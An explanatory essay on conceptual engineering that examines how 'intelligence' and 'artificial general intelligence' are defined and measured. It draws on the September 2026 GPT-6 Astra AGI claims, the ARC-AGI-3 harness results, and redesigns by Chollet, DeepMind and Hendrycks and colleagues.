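# Conceptual engineering of "intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence"

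## What conceptual engineering is and why these two terms are candidates

Conceptual engineering means asking what a concept should be, given what people need it for, and then trying to get the better concept into use. It differs from the more traditional philosophical task of describing the concepts people already have. Philosophers have practised it on truth, belief, gender, race and marriage, and astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they redefined "planet". "Intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are two newer candidates. AGI means, very roughly, a machine with the breadth of ability that a person has. Researchers use the term to set goals and companies use it to raise money, but they do not agree on what would count as AGI.

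### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." That Sunday Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Huang had an interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he had announced AGI's arrival twice before.

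On September 10, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over some seventy years, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, to recent benchmarks in which an agent has to find its way around a new environment.

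Astra's scores are high but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which has a model operate an ordinary computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The Society found no direct evaluation of Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also kept Astra's results separate from a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that OpenAI announced the same week. Readers might easily have credited the proof to Astra, but OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had found it and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

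The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the provider adapter. A harness is the software that passes the environment to the model and the model's moves back. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, which let Astra reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

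Most of the press reported the higher figure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase.

Nobody disputes either of Astra's scores, but which one bears on AGI depends on whether the candidate for AGI is the model alone or the model together with its memory and tools. Further measurement will not settle that question. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and OpenAI could quote ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on a "step change" in performance, but the foundation explicitly said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

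*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again only with a provider adapter. A perfect score does little to answer the objections that specialists had already raised in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further, saying that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against.

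The AGI Society was largely fair to the two men. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but as Roytburg noted, he didn't mention this definition in September. Brockman came closer to stating a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the real question is whether a system operates as one would expect of a real AI, something that learns from its user and adapts to what the user needs. This rough criterion is hardly a test. He also granted that people have their own definitions and that the single agreed moment his colleagues once expected never came.

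### Words, concepts and extensions

In a dispute like this one, the word, the concept and the extension can each vary. A word is a string of letters or sounds. A concept is what people grasp when they use the word with understanding, and we can picture it here as a rule that sorts things into those that count and those that do not. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to.

People have defined "AGI" in different ways. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Huang defines it as a system that can create a billion-dollar company. A third, widely cited definition is an AI that matches or surpasses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make such a standard concrete, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten tasks, such as writing an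 Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

No machine in 2015 met any of the three rules, so all three had the same, empty extension. But they differed in intension, which is what a term would pick out in each possible situation, including those that have not come about. People could therefore use the term for years without noticing that they meant different things by it, until more capable machines exposed the difference. A 2023 essay by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford adopted the rule that a system qualifies if it can do things it was not directly trained to do. By that rule, AGI had already arrived that year. By the well-educated-adult rule, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg after Astra's release, "we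 just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

Someone who applies one of these rules may be doing any of several things. In *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023) imagine a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. The philosopher may be doing conceptual analysis, reporting on the concept of war that people already have, in which case evidence about usage can refute the claim. The claim may instead be about war itself, whatever anyone's concept of it may be. Or the philosopher may be doing conceptual engineering, proposing that people adopt a concept under which such attacks count as acts of war, even if the present one leaves them out. A critic of such a proposal has to show that the new concept would serve people badly, not just that nobody currently talks that way.

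"AGI has arrived" is open to the same readings, and people who say it seldom indicate which they mean. Brockman's version is especially hard to classify. He told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now. On its face this is a forecast about how others will use the word, but coming from the president of the company that made the model, it may also be an attempt to bring that usage about. Philosophers use the phrase "metalinguistic negotiation" for disputes that look factual but are really about how people ought to use a word, and much of the September argument fits that description.

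### Four versions of the method

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the method its classic form in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a theoretical purpose. His example was "fish", a word that once covered roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists found that such animals have little else in common, and that a narrower concept was more useful. Carnap called this concept "piscis" and defined it as cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. He required a replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other three requirements allow. "Piscis" is less similar to the old concept because it excludes whales, but it is more fruitful because far more general statements hold of the animals that remain.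 In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2020) judges a concept's fruitfulness by how many interesting and explanatory claims it can figure in.

Carnap's purposes were theoretical, but Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, also allowed political ones. Her "ameliorative analysis" asks what a concept should be, given our legitimate purposes, which may include social justice. In a 2000 paper she proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. This definition departs from ordinary usage, since it excludes any woman whom nobody subordinates. But Haslanger wanted a concept that helps people see a pattern of oppression and end it, so the departure matters only if it gets in the way of that aim. A concept's usefulness also depends on the role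 it is meant to fill, and Chalmers adds that someone who accepts Haslanger's concept for social purposes might still want the older biological one for certain medical purposes.

Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) brought projects like these together and shaped much of the later debate. Cappelen defines conceptual engineering as assessing and improving our deficient "representational devices", meaning the words and concepts people use to describe the world. One of his main examples is a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and Chalmers about Otto, a man who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory. Clark and Chalmers held that "belief" ought to be used so that Otto believes what his notebook contains. Cappelen reads this as a proposal to improve the word. Chalmers welcomes the credit but recalls that he and Clark thought "belief" already covered Otto, and that the "ought" was a fallback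 for anyone who disagreed. If people making a proposal can be unsure whether they are describing a concept or revising it, the distinction is unlikely to be clear in press briefings.

Cappelen's talk of deficiency raises the question of what could make a concept deficient. Koch and colleagues report an objection by Jorem and Löhr, who argue that one intension cannot be better or worse than another. For example, whether "dog" picks out Chihuahuas is neither good nor bad in itself. The objection is strong against anyone who thinks a definition alone can reveal a concept's defects, but much weaker against Carnap or Haslanger. They first specify a purpose, such as supporting zoological generalisations or exposing oppression, and then judge the concept by how well it serves that purpose. Philosophers call this purpose the concept's function. Most disputes over the proper meaning of "intelligence"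 and "AGI" involve different views of what that function is.

Chalmers offers the broadest account of conceptual engineering. He models it on ordinary engineering, in which people design, build and assess things, and defines it as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. Designing a concept means specifying it, for example with a definition or a set of clear cases. Evaluating it means judging how well it plays its roles. Implementing it means using it oneself and getting others to use it. Chalmers thinks implementation is by far the hardest of the three, a social project that fails far more often than it succeeds.

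Chalmers also objects that Cappelen's definition covers only repairing concepts. Civil engineers build new bridges as well as fixing old ones, so he distinguishes re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an existing concept, from de novo engineering, which builds a new one. "Epistemic injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers, is an example of de novo engineering.

Conceptual engineers also have to choose a label. In same-word engineering, an old word gets a new meaning, as with Haslanger's "woman". In different-word engineering, the new concept gets its own word. Chalmers calls these "homonymous" and "heteronymous" engineering, and his example of the second is Ned Block's treatment of "consciousness". In 1995 Block argued that the word conflated several things, including access consciousness, roughly the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding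 action and speech, and phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. He added a qualifier to the old word for each, rather than redefining "consciousness" to mean only the first. Readers can therefore see the link to the old topic and tell which concept is meant.

Chalmers thinks the choice of label would make no theoretical difference to an ideal reasoner. But people are not ideal reasoners, and words have associations and influence apart from their meaning, which Cappelen calls their lexical effect. In Chalmers's example, a legislature could give same-sex couples a new status called "civil union", but the new term would lack the legal roles and prestige that "marriage" already has. Reusing an old word keeps that influence, although it also causes confusion when the word has several meanings in use at once, and a large community of speakers will go on using it as before.

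### How "AGI" came by its meanings

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is a product of different-word engineering. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could take over essentially any industrial or military task that calls for human intelligence. Few people picked it up. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to a small group of researchers around Ben Goertzel. The group used it as the title of a book in 2007 and founded an annual conference the following year.

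They needed a new label because "artificial intelligence" no longer meant what they wanted. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes a community that persisted through the lean years of the 1990s, when, Goertzel recalls, anyone who talked of building thinking machines looked like a crank. Respectable AI research produced programs for specialized tasks. Adding the word "general" distinguished the older goal of building thinking machines from that research, much as Block's qualifiers distinguish the kinds of consciousness.

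This community used the term to emphasize breadth and treated level of performance as a separate matter. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass on their way to superintelligence. A system can be broad without performing well, or the reverse. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Later speakers have merged the two dimensions. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

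Companies changed the concept again while keeping the word. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which moved the criterion from what a system can do in general to what it can do in the labour market. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, so the definition hides a value judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, which leaves open which humans, and smarter at what. These definitions had consequences outside philosophy, since the arrival of AGI was for a time a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It no longer is, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing that the term is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself says it has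 become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said so in nearly the same words, and recently called the term poorly defined and irrelevant.

This looks like what Chalmers calls same-word re-engineering, though nobody announced it. Each group kept the term "AGI", and the excitement attached to it, but changed the criterion for applying it. The problem is what Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call an illusion of consensus, in which a shared term gives the false impression that people share a goal. They do not think contested words are bad as such. Privacy and fairness are contested too, and some scholars hold that argument over privacy keeps the concept adaptable as technology and society change. A contested word causes problems when people fund a project, sign a contract or announce a milestone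 as though it had one meaning.

"Intelligence" is a harder case, and "AGI" inherits its difficulties. Turing faced them in 1950. By Brockman's account in the Stratechery interview, Turing saw that "intelligent" had no good definition and substituted a test, which a machine would pass if a human could not tell its conversation from another human's. Turning a concept into a test with a stated procedure is called operationalization, and Turing's version may be the first piece of conceptual engineering in the history of AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science have studied human intelligence for generations and still do not agree on what it is. Meanwhile, they say, AI developers define it in ways that suit benchmarks or sales and still benefit from the word's positive connotations.

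Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better. For Bach, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. If intelligence is instead what a system can do once trained, the size of the training set doesn't matter. Astra's benchmark results could therefore persuade someone who holds the second view but not Bach, even if neither has any facts wrong.

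The two terms also differ as candidates for revision. "AGI" is about thirty years old, and a few laboratories now strongly influence its public use. "Intelligence" is an everyday English word, and teachers, employers and psychologists had settled uses for it long before computers existed. By Chalmers's reasoning about old words, a new meaning for "intelligence" would have more influence if people adopted it, but they would be much less likely to adopt it.

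### Five positions and three questions

People who have thought about the two terms fall into roughly five camps. Some would redesign them for science, so that they support measurement and explanation. Others would redesign them for safety and policy, so that they pick out the capabilities that regulators and developers need to watch for. A third group, concerned with social justice, asks how being ranked by "intelligence" has affected people and still affects them. The other two camps oppose all three of these approaches. One would split the terms into several more specific ones or retire them, and the other would leave them alone, because its members think the terms work well enough or that changing them would make things worse.

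These camps disagree on three questions. The first, topic continuity, is whether people who adopt a redesigned "intelligence" are still talking about what everyone else was asking about. The second is whether anybody can make such a change in public use, which Cappelen doubts. The third is who is entitled to decide what the words should mean, given that some of the most influential speakers also sell AI systems.

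## Redesigning the terms for science

People who would redesign "intelligence" and "AGI" for science start from the problem that a machine can master a task without the broader abilities people use for it, as chess showed. In 1973 the computer scientist and cognitive psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning. Many people expected that a machine would need those abilities to master the game. IBM's Deep Blue then beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using built-in chess knowledge and a search through possible moves, and it could do nothing else. According to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), researchers had learned how to build a chess program but hardly anything about human cognition.

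François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the first of the ARC tests in his paper. He thinks the mistake came from inferring general ability from skill, which is safe for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general capacity to learn it. But a program can play well because its designers put the knowledge in. In people, skill and the ability to acquire it usually go together, so one word can cover both. Machines can have the first without the second, just as whales live in water without being fish.

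### What a research field needs from its concepts

In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, Grote and Huang describe five uses of concepts in the field: unifying results, explaining behaviour, guiding the development of new methods, helping practitioners choose between models, and defining what regulators regulate. The case for a scientific redesign rests on the first three, and the inherited concept of intelligence is poorly suited to all of them.

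"Loss function", the quantity that a training process tries to minimise, is a good unifying concept because it lets researchers prove results that hold for both image recognition and language processing. "Robustness" is a poor one. Some groups use it for resistance to inputs that an adversary has subtly altered, and others for coping with ordinary changes in the environment, so two teams can publish findings about the same model that seem to conflict but don't. "Intelligence" is even worse. Chollet recalls that a 2007 survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on some 70 definitions.

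Grote and Huang's example of redesigning a term for explanation is "regularization", which used to mean the techniques that developers deliberately apply to stop a model from memorising its training data. Experiments then showed that those techniques could not account for how well deep neural networks handle new data. Researchers responded by adding "implicit regularization", for the similar effect that the training procedure may have without anyone intending it. A purely skill-based concept of intelligence has similar trouble explaining the performance of OpenAI Five, a system that played a version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days. These defeats are puzzling if intelligence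 is skill, but they are what one would expect if the skill came from practising nearly every situation the system was likely to meet.

Even a loosely borrowed concept can guide development. Engineers took "attention" from cognitive science, with little regard for how it works in brains, and it became the key mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Grote and Huang see little harm in such borrowing when it only inspires new methods. They object when researchers use human psychological terms and tests to assess a finished model, because those tests miss weaknesses peculiar to models. They also warn that a revision that makes a concept more useful for one purpose may make it less useful for another, so anyone proposing a new definition has to say which purpose it is for.

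### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns its priors and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. Priors are what the system starts with, whether evolution or a programmer supplied them, and experience is practice or training data. He also adjusts for generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has practised on.

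These adjustments matter because developers can increase a system's skill by adding either priors or data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that pairs situations with good responses and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could do well at any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

Chollet's redesign keeps the association of intelligence with flexibility. It drops the ideas that high skill alone is evidence of intelligence and that a general intelligence would work everywhere. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person does well at many sports, but no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding short routes through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules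 a computer can follow. "General" therefore means general over some range, and Chollet thinks the human range is the only one researchers can sensibly test at present.

This measure is a matter of degree, so it changes how systems rank more than it sorts them into intelligent and unintelligent. Deep Blue and OpenAI Five rank much lower, while a modest program that learns unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples ranks higher. In Chollet's view, a finished chess program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof, because the intelligence lay in the engineers who wrote the program. ARC Prize extends the idea to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could meet that standard while knowing very little at the start.

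### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B both score 80 out of 100 on a new game, A after 10 hours of practice and B after 10,000. They are equally intelligent under a performance concept of intelligence, and B becomes more intelligent than A if it keeps practising and reaches 85.

A is far ahead in both cases if intelligence is defined as learning efficiency. A crude measure of this is the score divided by the hours. A gained 8 points per hour and B gained 0.008, a thousandfold difference that B's five extra points hardly change.

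However, the crude ratio leaves out the priors. If A's designers gave it the rules and a library of good strategies, while B started with nothing, A's 10 hours are little evidence of its intelligence. Chollet compares systems that start with similar knowledge, so we can't use his concept to rank A and B without knowing what each started with. One game is also not enough to rank them, because his definition covers a range of tasks.

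Someone who only wants this game played well has no reason to prefer A. Chollet accepts this and says that performance is the right measure when the task is the whole goal. But the equal scores don't show which system will cope better with the next game. If both systems started from the same point, a researcher should expect A to do better.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it is to apply the concept to a real system. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median count among those who finished it. With the provider adapter, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and machines, and acknowledges that Astra crossed it.

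But the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out Astra's training, where most of its equivalent of B's 10,000 hours would be. People also start with a great deal from evolution and years of living, which is why Chollet wanted tests that assume only what he thinks humans are born with: basic expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He added that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a frontier language model meets this condition.

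Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and values the brain's energy use at 0.067 cents of electricity per game. Astra is more efficient than people in actions, but these figures suggest it is not more efficient in energy. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, wants to count both data and energy, and would reserve "AGI" for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

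### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's redesign concerns "AGI" rather than "intelligence". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, examined nine existing definitions and proposed a grid with two dimensions. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, and has two values, narrow and general. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

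| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it stays in the narrow column however well it performs.

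The redesign keeps the early AGI researchers' emphasis on breadth, but it no longer requires consciousness, human-like thinking, a body or actual deployment. It also replaces the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. Surprisingly, Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI", although they thought that "Competent AGI", which no public system had then reached, best matched most earlier uses of the term. Rival definitions fit at different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived in 2023 fits at "Emerging", and OpenAI's economic definition fits better at "Virtuoso".

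Morris and colleagues did not provide a test with their grid. They left open which tasks a system must pass and what share of them, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. The grid's two-valued treatment of generality has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

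*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) supplied much of what was missing. Morris and Legg co-wrote this paper too. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers give the system and people the same private, independently checked tasks under the same conditions, then plot where the system falls among the people.

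The result is a profile, which suits systems with uneven capabilities better than a single level does. The human comparison group also changes, from people with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This matters for skills such as coding. Few adults can program, so a system could outperform nearly all of them and still be worse than the median programmer.

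In the dispute over Astra's two scores, Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and nobody uses the model alone. By that reasoning, the score Astra obtained with OpenAI's own memory features is the more informative one. They admit it is awkward that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

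The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to build tests for it.

### A psychometric score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and defined AGI with a numerical score. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognitive ability according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The definition has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and 100%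 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

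The redesign keeps the ordinary idea that a generally intelligent being is something like a capable person, but it drops economic value and the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten machine abilities leave out six of the sixteen entries on a standard list of human abilities, all of them physical or sensory, such as touch and smell.

This definition excludes from AGI a system that does most office work superbly but forgets everything between sessions, though that system might satisfy OpenAI's charter. It also counts a system as AGI if it matches one well-educated adult, even if it could not outperform any professional at their own job.

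Equal weighting is the most questionable choice. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it to reward breadth, but with a plain sum a system can reach 90% with no lasting memory, which would be a severe disability in a person. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that general intelligence in humans means being adequate in every area, and varies the formula for combining the ten scores to see how models fare when weaknesses count for more. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would lower its total from 57% to zero.

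These scores are now out of date, and as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had added no later model to their project page. Results on other tests are a poor guide to what a newer model would score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's FrontierMath result and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could not raise the total. A higher total would have to come from memory, vision, hearing, speed or the few points still missing in reasoning and knowledge. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 show that it can keep useful information through a long game. Under this definition, however, long-term storage also includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder, which the games do not test.

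### Carnap's requirements applied

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the three redesigns measure different quantities, though they can still agree. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, none of the three redesigns supported the claim. Only a looser definition based purely on performance did. One person did all the scoring. The evidence also predates Astra, so the agreement may not have lasted.

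Carnap's four requirements were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does best on similarity, since most people would think first of an educated adult as an example of general intelligence. DeepMind's higher levels are also close to older uses of "AGI", but calling a 2023 chatbot "Emerging AGI" stretches the term. Chollet's definition departs furthest from the old concept. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the sprawling everyday notion comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, while granting that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. People call an experienced doctor intelligent partly for what the doctor already knows. Carnap accepted a concept of fish that no longer included whales, so this departure doesn't necessarily rule out Chollet's proposal, but it does expose it to the philosopher P. F.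 Strawson's complaint that an exact replacement can change the subject.

The psychometric proposal is the most exact on paper because it produces a numerical score, but two assessors could well disagree on that score. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a large set of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone may assess by hand whether a system can do the tasks. DeepMind's 2023 levels use precise percentiles but don't specify the set of tasks, and the 2026 protocol fixes the procedure and the human sample but still needs tests. Chollet gives a mathematical definition, but Bennett objects that it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No general procedure can compute that length, and it varies with the machine chosen to run the program. The ARC tests are exact, but they measure something narrower than Chollet's definition.

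Chollet's concept has been the most fruitful. It explains why researchers learned so little from Deep Blue and why OpenAI Five was so brittle. It also led to a test that strong models failed in informative ways. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and a review of 160 replays and reasoning traces found cases where a model understood what an action did but misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's failed prediction about action efficiency also counts in the concept's favour, because a vaguer concept would not have supported a prediction that could fail. The psychometric definition has produced one such finding, the zero for memory storage, which identifies a specific weakness for developers to work on. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also uses the definition's ten abilities, reducing eight of them to two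 dimensions. DeepMind's levels explain less, because calling a system "Competent" describes how well it performs but not why.

The levels are the simplest of the three, since they fit on one page, but Carnap considered simplicity the least important of his requirements. His method therefore supports Chollet's concept fairly strongly for research on learning. It gives no reason to drop the other two, because they redesign "AGI", while Chollet's redesigns "intelligence". A laboratory could use skill-acquisition efficiency to compare training methods and a ten-part profile to describe the resulting system, but it would need to publish them under different names to avoid confusion.

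### Judging definitions by the research they open

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chopra treats having several definitions of intelligence as an advantage. Chopra adopts pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of Charles Peirce and William James, which judges ideas by their consequences. On this view, a definition of intelligence is good if it suggests benchmarks, exposes ways of failing, predicts behaviour or guides the design of systems. Chopra rejects both the view that intelligence has an essence to be discovered and the view that arguments about it are word games researchers should ignore.

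The method has two steps. The first is to separate the possible meanings of a loaded term and ask how anyone would know that an answer was right. The second is to find, for each meaning, a related question that an experiment could answer. Chopra applies this to the dispute over whether language models have "world models". "World" might mean the physical world, a game or a field such as chemistry, and "model" might mean a set of equations, a prediction of the next state or a structure inside the network that researchers can read out. Each pairing leads to a different experiment, and papers that seem to contradict each other are often about different pairings.

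The method would replace the September argument about whether AGI has arrived with questions such as how much practice Astra needs in an unfamiliar setting, or whether it retains a correction a week later. Researchers can make progress on both questions without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

The proposal resembles Carnap's, but it puts nearly all the weight on fruitfulness and very little on similarity. That makes it more tolerant but less able to rule anything out, since almost any definition of intelligence will suggest some benchmark. A definition's consequences are also hard to predict, and a bad one can occupy a field for years. The quest for a chess champion led to a great deal of research, and it would have done very well on Chopra's test in 1975. Pragmatists can answer that predicting behaviour is also part of the test, and that the chess-based concept eventually failed on that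 count. This is a fair answer, but it means that the test may take decades to identify a bad definition.

### Adopting a concept because it is measurable

The main objection to all these redesigns is that researchers may adopt a substitute because they can measure it, then forget that it is a substitute. Such substitutions date back to the start of the field, when Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. Grote and Huang give a more recent example from work on fairness, where a simple statistical criterion can stand in for complex ideas about justice. Once the criterion becomes the target, people may stop thinking about what it leaves out. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

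Grote and Huang themselves hold that a concept nobody can turn into a test is unlikely to influence machine learning, and they attribute the spread of Chollet's definition partly to its benchmark and the million-dollar prize competition built on it. If they are right, then even when researchers are careful, the field favours measurable concepts whether or not they are the best ones. A richer concept of intelligence that included judgement or wisdom would be adopted less widely than a poorer one with a benchmark.

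Astra's launch gives the objection some support. OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, and TNW wrote that the company had declared the AGI era based on that score. Brockman named no test when he made his claim, so TNW probably overstates the connection. But the press was soon treating a score meant to measure one part of learning efficiency as a measure of general intelligence.

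Defenders of redesign can fairly reply that doing without explicit measures does not protect the richer concept. Chollet argues that when a field has no explicit definition of intelligence, it relies on implicit ones, and that this is how AI research came to spend decades on board games. Critics can at least attack an explicit definition, and they can also judge a test against it. The objection above that ARC-AGI-3 ignores Astra's training, for example, comes from Chollet's own definition. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it is now looking for harder things to test, such as open-ended innovation. DeepMind's researchers have taken similar precautions. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and Burnell and colleagues say that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need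 further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

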